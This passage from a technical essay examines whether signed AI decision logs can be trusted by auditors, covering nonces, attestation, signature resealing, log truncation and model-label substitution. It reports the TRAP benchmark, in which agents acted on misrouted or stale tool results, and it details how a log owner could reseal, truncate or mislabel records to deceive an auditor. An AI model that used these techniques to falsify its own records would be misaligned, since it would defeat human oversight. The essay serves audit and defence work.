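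A nonce needs a similar tie to its session. *Requesting a Freshness Nonce for Attestation Evidence in Certificate Signing Requests* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026), an IETF working group draft, covers devices that attach hardware evidence when they ask an authority for a certificate. The authority issues a nonce, optionally with an expiry time (600 seconds in the draft's example). It can't read the evidence, so it can't tell from the contents which nonce belongs to which request. The draft therefore requires the nonce exchange and the certificate request to share a session or transaction identifier. If the authority can't match the two, it must not treat the request as linked to the nonce.

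### The auditor who comes later

All of this works best for someone who takes part when the answer is given, but the auditor in the lender's case comes afterwards. Suppose record 41 contains the nonce that the applicant's software chose in June. To the applicant, this is good evidence that the answer was new, but to the auditor it is a random string that could have come from anyone at any time. As Tsyrulnikov writes in the AIR draft, "a later auditor who did not issue or observe that nonce cannot infer freshness". The auditor can't rely on the record's time instead, because the program that signs the receipt also writes the time.

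The hardware attestation shows that an attested program held the signing key, but it doesn't show when the program handled a given request either, because a program usually obtains the attestation once, when it starts.

The applicant could disclose the nonce and swear to the date, but the auditor would have to trust the applicant, who may also have a reason to cheat. Someone with a genuine March approval and its March nonce could claim to have sent that nonce in June. The nonce protects the party who chose it, but nobody else can tell when they chose it. The auditor could avoid the problem by issuing nonces in advance, for example to test applicants, or by having applicants deposit a hash of each nonce when they send it. Nobody will have done either for the great majority of past records.

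The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the general framework AIR builds on, lists epoch identifiers as a third way to establish freshness, alongside synchronised clocks and nonces. An epoch identifier is a value that a trusted party sends out at intervals. A record that contains June's value can't date from March, provided nobody could have predicted the value. A later auditor could look the value up, which isn't possible with a private nonce. Tsyrulnikov suggests epoch identifiers for verifiers who don't trust the program's clock, but AIR has no field for them yet. An epoch identifier also establishes only the earliest possible date of a record. To establish the latest possible date, someone outside the lender has to timestamp the record, as a ledger can.

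### A verifier that never compared the nonce

A nonce also fails if the verifier never checks it. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, August 2026) reported this flaw in widely available reference code. Project Veraison is an open-source verifier for hardware attestation. It starts a session, issues a nonce, receives the evidence and returns a signed verdict of "affirming" for good evidence or "contraindicated" for bad.

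Sokolov found the gap while extending the earlier experiment with the emulated security chip. That experiment's minimal checking program could return four verdicts, one of them for expired evidence. Sokolov replaced the program with Veraison, which still handled the other three cases, returning "affirming" for a good quote and "contraindicated" for a changed outcome or a damaged signature. Nothing Sokolov submitted produced the verdict for expired evidence.

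A search of the relevant source code for "nonce" and for the name of the quote's nonce field found nothing. The code checked the signature and the software hashes but never compared the nonce in the quote with the one Veraison had issued. The signed verdict contained the right nonce, which suggested that Veraison had compared the two, but Veraison had copied it from its own session. Anyone who captured one good quote could resubmit it later and get an affirming verdict, whatever had happened to the machine since, as long as the key and the reference hashes stayed the same.

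Sokolov then read the code for other kinds of hardware. Veraison leaves the comparison to each scheme. Both schemes for security chips lacked it, although Sokolov tested only one of them in operation. The three schemes for other platforms, including Arm's and AMD's, had it.

The repair adds one line of code that passes the quote's nonce to Veraison's policy engine, and a short policy rule that compares it with the session's nonce. The rule must first convert between two text encodings of the nonce, or honest evidence would fail. With both changes in place, Veraison rated a quote affirming in its own session and contraindicated when Sokolov replayed the identical bytes in a new one.

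Sokolov reported the problem to the project on 28 June 2026. A contributor proposed a change on 10 July, and a maintainer approved it. The change passes the nonce on and adds replay tests, but it omits the rule that compares the two nonces, so whoever runs the verifier still has to supply that rule. Sokolov stresses that this is reference code, not a production service. The emulated chip matters little here, because the missing comparison is in the verifier.

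### Genuine results in the wrong task

An auditor can question whether a record belongs to the case, but software agents often act immediately on whatever a tool returns. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when a real, unaltered tool result reaches an agent in the wrong place. In its main example, one task looks up order 1837 and a separate task is supposed to cancel order 2941. When the lookup result appears in the second task, the agent cancels order 1837.

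Accidents can cause this as well as attacks. Zhi and colleagues cite a production report of one conversation's data leaking into another's tool calls, and a security flaw in a common toolkit for connecting agents to tools, which could send correct responses to the wrong client. Their benchmark covers 19 settings, from email to prescriptions, and four types of failure:

- *Wrong task:* a result about one object turns up in a task about another.
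- *Stale context:* the result was right when the tool produced it, but someone has since withdrawn the approval or changed the object.
- *Duplicate effect:* a result the agent has already used makes it carry out the same action again.
- *Wrong order:* several genuine results arrive in an order that doesn't match the events.

In each test, an agent completed a task and obtained a real result. The test program stored the result and later delivered it unchanged to another task, or to a later stage of the same one. A separate checker then inspected the files, messages or accounts that the agent had altered. The main experiment delivered results to another task, and covered eight models, three agent frameworks and seven settings, normally with ten runs of each combination. On average, 64.9% of runs ended in a wrong final state.

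| Model | Runs ending in a wrong state |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.9% |

The choice of framework made little difference. The other three types were harder for the models because the result was about the right object and only its timing was wrong. In file sharing, these types caused errors in every run for at least 21 of the 24 model-framework combinations. Qwen3.8-Max never shared the wrong file in the wrong-task test but failed every run of the other three types.

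These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. In the email test, the user told the agent to verify attachment B, but added that it could act on another approved object if one was visible while that check was still running. An agent that sent attachment A was arguably following instructions. The 98.9% average for the full benchmark also comes from one model, GPT-5.5, in one framework. The differences between models are better evidence, since all of them received the same instructions.

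Warnings helped only partly. When GPT-5.5 could see fields giving the result's age and version, its error rate fell from 100% to 60% on very old results but didn't fall on moderately old ones. An explicit notice that someone had revoked the approval cut the rate to 20%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made no errors when the tool result contained a planted instruction to act on the wrong object, but they often acted on the same result when it lacked the instruction and so contained nothing suspicious.

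Signing the tool results would not have prevented any of this, because every result was authentic. A result's relevance, unlike its authenticity, also depends on the task. Zhi and colleagues write relevance as a function B(r, C), which is 1 if result r belongs in context C and 0 otherwise. For record 17, B is 1 for the March application and 0 for the June one. A signature check takes a record and a key, so it can't tell the two cases apart unless the record also names its context and the checker compares that with its own context.

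Zhi and colleagues tested three defences that make this comparison outside the model, in the gateway through which tool results and actions pass:

- *Call identifiers:* the gateway delivers a result only if it answers the call that is now waiting.
- *One-use tickets:* every action that changes something needs an unused ticket from the current session.
- *State numbers:* each object has a number that rises with every relevant change, and the gateway blocks an action based on a result with an older number.

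In the email and file-sharing tests, run with GPT-5.5 in one framework, each defence cut wrong final states to zero, and none blocked a legitimate action in the follow-up runs. With tickets and state numbers, the agent still saw the old result and tried the wrong action in 80% to 100% of runs, but the gateway blocked that action.

A simpler defence checked only that the result and the task concerned the same object, and it failed in the same way as the request hash does for the lender. It blocked results from other tasks, but in every run it let the agent repeat a finished action on the same file, and it also accepted stale and out-of-order results. The March approval and the June application likewise concern the same person and the same loan.

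The gateway in these tests was honest. The lender would run its own gateway, so tickets and call identifiers would keep old data away from its assistant but would not stop the lender from showing record 17 to an auditor.

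## Can an edited record be sealed again so that it still verifies?

Swaps and replays leave the record as the signer made it. In a reseal, the attacker edits the record and then redoes the hashes and signatures that cover it. Whether the edited record then verifies depends mostly on who holds the signing key.

Suppose a former employee of the lender has a copy of the log but not the private key. He rewrites the refusal in record 41 so that it mentions the applicant's nationality, and the old signature no longer verifies. He can't make a new one that verifies under the lender's public key, because a sound signature scheme is *unforgeable*, meaning that nobody without the private key can sign a new message so that it verifies under the matching public key. But this guarantee covers only the lender's public key, and he can generate his own key pair and sign the changed record with that.

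### Signing again under another key

The crude method takes a few minutes. The employee generates a key pair, edits record 41, recomputes the hashes up to record 60, signs all 60 records with his own private key, and sends the auditor the log together with his public key. Every signature and hash link verifies. The auditor can detect this only by comparing that public key with one obtained separately from the lender.

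AIR receipts contain no key identifier. In Tsyrulnikov's design, the verifier gets the public key through a separate channel, such as the hardware attestation or a key registry. An identifier inside the receipt would give little protection, since a forger would put in one for his own key.

A verifier may also need to know which keys to distrust. The released version of *BioFirewall* issues a "design passport", a signed certificate that a genome-editing plan went through its screening. It signs each passport with a development key that it generates at installation and keeps in the same process as the screening program. Every such passport records this in its signed part, where nobody can remove it without the key. A verifier can refuse the passport, but the software leaves that choice to whoever deploys it.

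Both these passports and the receipts in *aiAuthZ* use HMAC, a keyed hash in which one secret both makes and checks the seal. HMAC is fast, but anyone who can check a record can also reseal it. If the lender's log worked this way, the auditor would need the secret, and the lender could claim that the auditor had made any awkward record. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that its receipts don't give third parties the non-repudiation of a public-key signature.

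### When one signature fits two keys

The employee could also keep the lender's signature and look for a different public key under which it verifies. *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures* (Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues, 2021) studies the properties that rule out this kind of attack. One of them, *exclusive ownership*, means that a signature verifies under only one public key.

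An RSA signature can be valid under more than one public key. An RSA public key is a pair of numbers (n, e), and a signature s is valid if s^e, divided by n, leaves a remainder equal to the padded hash of the message. Someone who has s and the message can choose a new n, made from primes that make this equation easy to solve for the exponent, and then solve it. This gives them a different, working key pair whose public key verifies the old signature.

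An early version of the protocol behind Let's Encrypt, a service that issues website certificates automatically, was vulnerable to this attack. To prove control of a website, the owner signed a challenge and placed the signature on the site or in its domain records. If the signature was still there, an attacker could construct a new key pair whose public key verified it, then claim to have placed it. The service would then issue the attacker a certificate for the owner's site, even though nobody had forged a signature in the textbook sense.

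Cremers and colleagues distinguish several versions of exclusive ownership. In the "conservative" version, the attacker looks for a new key under which the signature verifies on the same message. A rival company could use such a key to present the lender's record as its own. In the "destructive" version, the signature must verify under the new key on a different message. The employee could use such a key to present his doctored record with the lender's real signature. In the strongest version, the attacker can choose both keys and both messages, so it also covers a lender that wants to leave unclear which key it used.

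A related property, *message-bound signatures*, means that a signature fits only one message under a given key. Two common schemes, DSA and ECDSA, don't guarantee it when a dishonest signer picks the key. Ed25519, the scheme AIR uses, shows how a bad key can do this. A signature there consists of a point R on a curve and a number S, and it is valid if

```
[S]B = R + [k]A        with k = hash( R, A, message )
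```

Here B is a fixed point that everyone uses and A is the public key. Suppose a signer publishes the curve's identity point, which acts as zero in addition, as its key. Then [k]A is zero for every message, so any pair (R, S) with R = [S]B is a valid signature on every message. With such a key, the lender could show a refusal today and an approval tomorrow under the same signature.

The AIR draft requires verifiers to reject small-order points, the small group of keys that includes this one. Cremers and colleagues cite a proof that the version of Ed25519 in LibSodium, a widely used cryptographic library, provides both exclusive ownership and message-bound signatures. The lender's chained log would add a second obstacle, because record 42 contains the old h(41). A standalone receipt lacks this protection because no following record contains its hash.

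### Signing a text without having read it

*Non-re-signability* means that an attacker who sees a signature but doesn't know the message can't produce a second signature on that message under a different key. RSA lacks this property too, because the signature and public key reveal the padded hash, and the attacker needs only the hash to sign.

Jackson and colleagues described the property in 2019. They also found an attack on protocols for choosing secure routes through a network, which works when the signature scheme lacks the property. Each node on a route signs a secret key that it will share with the endpoint. A malicious node could replace an honest node's signature with an accomplice's, even though neither the malicious node nor its accomplice knew the secret. The endpoint would then believe that its data had avoided the honest node.

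Cremers and colleagues then gave the first formal definition, as a game. A program generates a key pair, picks a message, signs it, and gives the attacker the public key, the signature and perhaps some information about the message. The attacker wins by returning a different public key and a signature on the hidden message that verifies under that key. The message must be hard to guess, or the attacker could guess it and sign it normally.

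The lender's seven-field format fails this test in a small way. The lender signs h(i), and record 42 contains h(41). Someone who has only record 42 can therefore sign h(41) with their own private key and claim authorship of record 41 without having seen it.

The construction that Cremers and colleagues propose, BUFF (for "beyond unforgeability features"), aims to supply all three properties for any unforgeable scheme:

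```
h          = H( message, public key )
signature  = ( Sign( private key, h ), h )
```

The signer hashes the message together with its own public key, signs the hash, and attaches the hash to the signature. The verifier recomputes the hash from the message and the public key it expects, compares it with the attached one, and then checks the signature over it. A different key or message gives a different hash, so the comparison fails even if the key is a weak one under which every signature check passes. This makes the signature longer by one hash.

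Cremers and colleagues compared BUFF with three earlier constructions by Pornin and Stern, assuming that an attacker may use weak keys:

| What the signer sends | Fits one key only | Fits one message only | Resists re-signing of an unseen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| signature on the message, hash of the message | no | yes | no |
| signature on the message, hash of the public key | yes | no | no |
| signature on the hash of message and key | no | no | no |
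| the same, with that hash attached (BUFF) | yes | yes | yes, in the 2021 analysis |

The difference between the last two rows is the attached hash. Without it, a weak key that accepts any signature would accept this one too. Newer schemes don't necessarily do better than old ones. Cremers and colleagues examined candidates for quantum-resistant standards and found that Dilithium had exclusive ownership but Falcon, as then submitted, did not.

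Later work has qualified the last entry in the table. *Sandwich BUFF* (Fehr, Huang and Kastner, 2025) recounts that an earlier paper had proved a strong impossibility result for the original definition of non-re-signability. A weaker definition followed, which BUFF meets if one treats the hash function as perfectly random. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 process their input piece by piece, and for these Fehr and colleagues found a simple attack on even the weaker definition. The attack assumes that the attacker learns the intermediate hash value reached at the end of the message. Because BUFF hashes the public key after the message, the attacker can continue from that value with a different key. Fehr and colleagues propose a small change to BUFF and prove that the modified version meets the weaker definition with the two main designs of piecewise hash function.

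These corrections matter little for the lender's log. BUFF's exclusive ownership and message binding don't depend on them, because breaking either would take two inputs with the same hash. The attack also needs a leak that is hard to imagine in an audit, where the cheat normally has the whole text. BUFF would stop the trick with record 42 only if the lender hashed the full record with its key. If it hashed only h(41) with the key, anyone who knew h(41) could do the same with their own key.

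None of these constructions can prevent someone who has the text of a record from signing it with their own key. The resulting signature will be valid, so the auditor has to know beforehand whose key to expect.

### Tying the key to attested code

Hardware attestation offers one way to know this. It can show that a certain program ran in a protected area, and the auditor would like to conclude that the program signed the receipt. The key substitution attack in Tsyrulnikov's AIR draft shows how this inference can fail. An attacker who can run code inside the protected program proceeds as follows:

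1. The attacker copies out the private key that signs receipts.
2. The attacker obtains a fresh attestation document from genuine hardware, possibly for different software.
3. The attacker signs receipts with the stolen key and enters the hash of the new document in their `attestation_doc_hash` field.

A verifier that checks the signature and the document's hash finds both valid, and the hardware maker's signature on the document is also genuine. But nothing in the document connects it to the signing key, so the receipt is trusted on the reputation of a program that never signed it.

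The remedy is to put the public key into the document that the hardware signs. The program generates its key pair inside the protected area and passes the public key to the hardware. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the 32-byte public key goes into a field called `user_data`. Intel's TDX has only a 64-byte field for such purposes, so the program fills it with a hash of the receipt key, the key for the network connection, a session nonce and some labels. Most of these inputs are preceded by their length, so it is clear where each one ends.

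To conclude that the attested program signed the receipt, a verifier must check the signature, get the document whose hash is in the receipt, validate that document against the hardware maker's root key, and confirm that the public key in it is the one that verified the receipt. It must also compare the software hashes in the receipt with those in the document, byte for byte, and both with a list of acceptable values. The hashes that identify the application must be present. They are optional on TDX, so a dishonest program could omit them and report only the hashes of the underlying platform. The verifier must also reject hardware running in debug mode.

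Tsyrulnikov also forbids any other use of the key. If the same key signed login tokens, someone might find a token that also passes as a receipt.

The binding stops a thief who has the private key from using an unrelated attestation, but the thief can still point to the original one, which contains the stolen key. The defence therefore depends on the key staying inside the protected area. If a program that auditors have examined generates the key and never releases it, the lender can't use the key to sign an edited record either.

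Tsyrulnikov's own software carries out the full check only on Nitro. On Intel TDX and Google's Confidential Space, the receipt refers to a document from when the machine started, but the key is in a separate document. The draft puts this arrangement out of scope and treats such receipts as statements signed by a program whose identity is unproven. A verifier must also report which conclusion it reached, so that nobody mistakes this weaker one for the result of the full check.

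### The lender reseals its own log

Now suppose that the key sits on the lender's own server, as it does for most ordinary logs. The lender wants record 41 to contain a request for further documents instead of a refusal. It starts with that record and works forward:

```
record 41' = ( 41, H(request), H(milder text), H(model files),
               nonce, time, h(40) )
h'(41)     = H( record 41' )
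s'(41)     = Sign( lender's key, h'(41) )

record 42' = ( 42, ..., h'(41) )
h'(42)     = H( record 42' )
s'(42)     = Sign( lender's key, h'(42) )

   ... and so on to record 60
```

In record 41 only the response hash changes, and in each of the nineteen records after it only the previous hash changes. So 20 of the log's 420 fields differ from the originals, and the first 40 records are unchanged, including their signatures.

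The auditor now runs every available check. The table shows the outcome for three cheats: one who only edits record 41, one who also recomputes the hashes but has no key, and the lender.

| Check | Edits record 41 only | Recomputes hashes, no key | Lender, with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| displayed text matches the response hash | passes | passes | passes |
| application matches the request hash | passes | passes | passes |
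| signature on record 41 | fails | fails | passes |
| record 42 contains the hash of record 41 | fails | passes | passes |
| signatures on records 42 to 60 | pass | fail | pass |
| positions run from 1 to 60 | passes | passes | passes |
| nonce, time and model hash are as expected | passes | passes | passes |

The nonce doesn't help, even if the applicant chose it and kept a copy, because the lender leaves it in place and signs it again along with the new text. Binding all the fields together prevents anyone from changing one of them under an existing signature, but the lender creates a new signature.

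The middle column also shows why a chain without signatures is weak. In aiAuthZ, each row's hash covers the previous row's hash, a sequence number and the row's contents in canonical form, and uses no secret. The checking tool reports the first fault it finds and distinguishes a gap in the sequence numbers from a wrong previous hash or a wrong row hash. But if someone with privileged access rewrites the whole table, the tool finds no fault. The paper's author acknowledges that only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere would expose the change.

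BioFirewall can compute the chain with a secret key, which would catch someone who can write to the file but doesn't have the key. It wouldn't catch the administrator, who has both write access and the key. BioFirewall also has a hook for publishing the latest hash to a second party, but doesn't provide that service itself.

The work of resealing grows with the number of later records, so an early edit takes the least work. If the lender had decided to edit the record on the day of the refusal, before the assistant answered anyone else, it would have had to re-sign only that record.

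Any record or hash that left the lender's hands before the edit could expose the change. If the applicant received a copy of the original record 41 with its signature, there are now two different records for position 41, both signed with the lender's key, and the lender can't credibly deny either. A copy of the old h(60) would also reveal the edit, because the resealed log ends in a different value, which is why such hashes are deposited with outsiders. An auditor who has only the log and the public key can't tell the resealed version from an honest one.

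Some changes to an old row are legitimate, and a log can allow for them without resealing. For data protection, aiAuthZ erases the encrypted text of messages after a set period. The row hash covers a fingerprint of the text, so the chain still verifies once the text is gone, and a new entry records the erasure. The lender couldn't substitute different text, because it wouldn't match the fingerprint. But it could erase the original refusal this way, leaving the auditor with a valid record but no text to compare with it.

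### A shortened log also verifies

A simpler option for the lender, which doesn't require the key, is to delete records 41 to 60 and hand over the other 40. Each remaining signature is genuine, and each record contains the correct hash of the one before. Nothing in record 40 shows that the log continued, because record 41 didn't exist when record 40 was written. The general rule in BioFirewall's documentation is that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain".

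Deletions anywhere but the end of the log are easier to notice. If someone removes record 41 alone, record 42 contains a hash that matches no remaining record. If someone removes the first 40, the log no longer begins at position 1 with the agreed starting value. Only a cut at the end leaves no sign in the remaining records, and it removes the most recent entries, which are often the most embarrassing.

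A verifier can detect the cut only if it has the number of records or the latest hash from another source, and BioFirewall's checking tool accepts both. Without either, the auditor has only circumstantial evidence, such as a refusal letter dated in June when the log stops in May. The lender could blame a crash for the gap, or it could use its key to fill the gap with different records from position 41 onwards.

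Employees and intruders can also cut a log short, because that only requires permission to write to the file. Signing the records stops an outsider from editing them but not from deleting the latest ones.

### Keys that the machine destroys

Since the 1990s cryptographers have worked on a defence called *forward integrity*, which protects old entries even if an intruder later steals the key. The machine uses a new key for every record and destroys the old one. In its simplest form:

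```
tag(i)  = MAC( K(i), record i )
K(i+1)  = H( K(i) )          then erase K(i)
```

A message authentication code (MAC) is a seal made with a shared secret, and HMAC is one kind. An intruder who takes over the machine at record 50 finds that record's key, K(50). From it he can compute K(51) and all later keys, but he can't run the hash backwards to get K(41), so he can't reseal the refusal in record 41. The auditor, who kept the first key, can derive all the others and check every tag.

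*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents a modern system of this type called Nitro (unrelated to Amazon's enclaves), which protects the activity log of a Linux computer. An attacker who breaks in may leave traces in the log, then gain full control and try to remove them. Nitro seals each entry as soon as it is created and immediately overwrites the key, so the keys that sealed the traces are gone by the time the attacker has full control. Some earlier systems queued entries for later processing, so an attacker could alter them before they were sealed.

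Nitro keeps one running tag in memory and folds every new entry into it, instead of attaching a tag to each entry. It saves the running tag to disk from time to time so that an auditor can narrow down where any tampering happened.

If these saved tags were stored on disk in readable form, as in an earlier system called KennyLoggings, an attacker could truncate the log. They could delete the newest entries and present the tag saved just before them as the current one, and the shortened log would still verify. Nitro therefore encrypts each saved tag with a value derived from its secret state, then overwrites that value.

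Zhao and colleagues define security through a game that covers this case. The attacker chooses the entries, then receives the machine's current key and state, the running tag and the encrypted older tags. The attacker wins by producing a log and a tag that pass the auditor's check even though an entry from before the break-in is different or missing. Adding false entries at the end doesn't count as a win, because whoever controls the machine can always do that.

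Speed was the other obstacle. In the stress tests, competing systems lost 31% to 98% of entries because they couldn't keep up, while Nitro lost almost none. Nitro ran 10 to 25 times faster than its competitors in those tests and 2 to 10 times faster on realistic workloads. An AI assistant that answers a few loan applications a day would put far less strain on any of these systems.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the auditor picks the starting secret and that the attacker can't read the machine's protected memory before breaking in. The second assumption doesn't fit the lender, which has had full control of the server since the day it was installed and has no need to break in. The lender could copy the first key before the first record, let the machine erase its own copy as promised, and in September derive K(41) and every key after it. It could then reseal the log as before, computing new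 tags instead of signatures. If no auditor was involved in March, the first assumption fails too, because the lender will have picked the first key itself.

Public-key versions of the idea let an auditor check records without holding any secret, but the lender would still generate the first private key and could keep it. If the lender erases every copy of its keys, neither a later intruder nor its own management can rewrite the spring's records, but it can't prove to the auditor that no copy exists. An attested program comes closer to proving this, because the auditor can inspect code that generates the first key inside the protected area, never exports it and overwrites it after use.

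## Can an output be credited to the wrong model?

Keeping the signing key inside an attested program would stop the lender from rewriting record 41, but the program itself could still relabel the output by entering the wrong model hash when it first writes the record.

Suppose the auditor has cleared a large model, A, for credit decisions, but the lender answered the June application with a cheaper model, B. If the lender claims in September that A wrote the refusal, the auditor will find that A's hash doesn't match the one in record 41, provided the lender's software correctly recorded B's hash. The lender can't replace the recorded hash without resealing the log, because the signature covers that hash. If the record had no model hash, the auditor would find nothing in it to disprove the lender's claim.

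The lender could instead lie in June by having its software write A's hash into the record while B produces the output. Every check would then pass, because the signature binds the label to the output whether or not the label is correct, and nobody has altered the record since it was signed.

### A model's name and a model's hash

AIR receipts contain both a model hash and the model's name and version. The operator chooses the name and version as free text, such as "minilm-l6-v2" and "1.0.0". Two different models can share a name, and a name can stay the same while the model files change. Tsyrulnikov therefore tells implementers to use the model hash to bind a receipt to a model.

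An auditor can recompute the hash from the model's files only if they know how the operator computed it. An optional field names one of three methods: hashing a single file of weights, joining several files in filename order and hashing the result, or hashing a list of the files' individual hashes. The list can also cover the tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads. One model can have a different hash under each method, so an auditor who assumes the wrong method might accuse an honest lender. If the field is missing, the auditor can only compare the hash with a reference value.

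AIR leaves the comparison to the verifier's policy, which may check the hash, the name, both or neither. A verifier that checks only the name accepts any model the lender calls by the right name.

Even a correct hash covers only the files on disk. Before running them, the lender's software may *quantise* the weights (store each one with fewer bits) or rearrange the calculation for speed. The model in memory then produces slightly different numbers. The hash also leaves out settings such as the temperature. A later version of AIR could record these settings, but Tsyrulnikov points out that a verifier could only compare them with the expected values. It generally couldn't rerun the request to check that the program had used them, because accelerator chips don't give bit-identical results from one run to the next.

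### Which labels a verifier can check

Tsyrulnikov sorts AIR's eighteen fields into three classes, according to what evidence outside the receipt could confirm them:

| Class | Fields | What could confirm them |
|---|---|---|
| self-asserted | twelve fields, including the model's name and version, the hashing method, the issuer and the time | no independent evidence |
| externally corroborable | model hash, request hash, response hash, nonce | something the verifier already holds, such as a reference hash or the original text |
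| attestation-corroborable | software measurements, hash of the attestation document | the hardware's attestation, once the verifier has validated it |

The model hash is in the same class as the response hash, but a match proves less. If an auditor hashes the refusal letter and finds that hash in record 41, the auditor knows that the record concerns this letter. Finding A's hash there shows only that the program wrote it, and the lender could have copied it from the auditor's own report. Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that the hash alone doesn't prove that any program loaded or ran the files.

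The program itself copies the software measurements into the receipt, so they too are self-asserted until the verifier compares them with the hardware's document.

Self-asserted fields can still be evidence against whoever wrote them. AIR has a field that marks a receipt as "production" or "evaluation". A verifier making production decisions must reject receipts marked "evaluation", but it must not count "production" as evidence, since a dishonest program would write that anyway. Similarly, if record 41 named B, that would be good evidence against the lender, while A's name there would be very weak evidence in the lender's favor.

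### Names that don't stay with one system

The shadow APIs that failed identity checks in the audit Guan cites are unofficial resellers. A label from an official provider can mislead as well, often without any intent to deceive. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, treat a model name as a reference that has to lead back to one particular configuration, made up of weights, standing instructions, filters, software and hardware. They write r(i; c) for the configuration that name i reaches in circumstances c, such as a date, a region or a customer account:

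```
name i is stable over C  if  r(i; c) is the same configuration
                             for every c in C
```

A safety finding about a named model carries over from March to June only if the name is stable over that period.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model kept the same general name throughout. A log from that week that credits its answers to "GPT-4o" would be accurate, but an auditor couldn't tell from it which version had answered.

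Ristea and Mavroudis also tested the most detailed label that a provider offered, OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`. OpenAI returned this short code with each response and described it as identifying the backend configuration. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they repeatedly sent the same prompt to six model names, with fixed settings and from one account, and collected 11,600 codes for each name, 69,600 in all.

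| Model name | Share of the commonest code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Model names that include a date are supposed to refer to fixed versions, yet none of them had a stable code. This doesn't show that OpenAI changed the weights, because a new code could also reflect a different server or a software update, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code depends on. Each name had so many codes that most of the variation probably comes from the servers.

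The general name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 version, and gpt-4.1 shared 156 of its 223 with the April 2025 version. Ristea and Mavroudis attribute this to the general name pointing to a dated version, as OpenAI documents, so these overlaps are not evidence of substitution either. The other two dated versions shared no codes with any name. The measurements show that an auditor can't use these codes to establish that the configuration used in June was the one examined in March. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

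### Signed weights and the compressed copy

A lender that runs an open model on its own machines will often download a compressed (quantised) copy. The developer signs the hash of the full-precision weights, and someone else makes and publishes the quantised copy. If record 41 contains the signed hash, it credits the output to weights the lender didn't run. If it contains the hash of the quantised copy, the auditor can connect that copy to the signed original only by repeating the quantisation and comparing the bytes.

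In August 2026, Liu and Tsai checked what build information was published with the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for compressed models (*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, 2026). Of the 198 they could assess, none recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings for decimal arithmetic, partly because the format has no field for it. Only 19 stated which release of the compression software the publisher had used.

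The compressed files can sometimes be reproduced exactly. Liu and Tsai tried four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they matched none of the files in the format they targeted. They then supplied two missing details: whether the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single steps, which changes the rounding, and how many bits each part of the model received. Seven of eight files then matched exactly on x86 processors, and five of eight on ARM processors. One compiler setting gave identical files on all the platforms they tested and lowered quality by only 0.06% on a standard measure of text prediction, but the software doesn't use it by default.

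Signing the compressed file as well would show who published it, but a publisher who had planted a backdoor could sign it just as validly. The auditor can't tolerate small differences between builds either. In Liu and Tsai's tests, evenly scattered tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could hide among the harmless differences, and their statistics did not detect an edit aimed at one component. Even exact reproduction can miss an attack, because an attacker can craft full-precision weights that turn malicious only after an honest compression, and repeating the compression would reproduce the malicious result.

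### Hardware that hashes the model it loads

The most direct remedy for false labels is to stop the lender from writing them. Instead, a program in a trusted execution environment reads the model's files, hashes the bytes it loads, answers the request with that model, and includes the hash in the record it signs. The auditor inspects the program's code once to confirm that the label can't come from anywhere else. After that, the auditor checks that the hardware's attestation contains that code's hash and the signing key. The model's weights can stay secret because the auditor needs only a reference hash.

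Ristea and Mavroudis consider attestation the strongest option. Any change to the attested configuration changes the report, so it covers routine updates, different configurations for different customers, and a provider that deliberately tunes a new model to pass the auditor's tests. Even a harmless software update needs a new reference value, which adds work.

Large models usually run on accelerator chips, but an AIR receipt covers only the protected area on the main processor. Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting it as evidence that the accelerator was in a protected mode, so the verifier needs separate evidence from that device. The scheme also assumes nobody has broken the hardware. Companies such as Phala already run models this way, but Ristea and Mavroudis write that doing so at commercial scale takes special hardware, considerable engineering and a system for managing keys that AI services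 don't yet have. An auditor can't use any of this if the provider won't cooperate.

An audit result can also be attributed to the wrong model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and serves users a biased one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the benchmark inside a trusted execution environment, so that the attestation ties the score to one model and one set of tests. This lets the developer keep the weights private and the auditor keep the test questions private. The prototype ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama-3.1. If a later attestation from the lender's assistant contained the same model hash, the auditor could connect A's benchmark score to record 41.

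### Proofs that the right model did the work

A provider could also prove mathematically that A produced the answer. Complete proofs are slow, because the prover has to do expensive cryptography for every elementary step of the calculation. Anchuri and colleagues propose checking a small random sample instead. Their protocol works on a model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes from the layer before:

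1. After training, someone trustworthy publishes a commitment to A's weights, which is the top hash of a Merkle tree built over them.
2. The server answers a request and sends the output, together with a commitment to all the activations.
3. The client sends a random challenge. It selects one neuron (a single unit of the network) in the output layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
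4. The server reveals the activations and weights along that path, and the client checks them against the commitments.

For every neuron j on the path, the client also checks that

```
a(j) = f( sum over i of  w(i,j) * a(i) )
```

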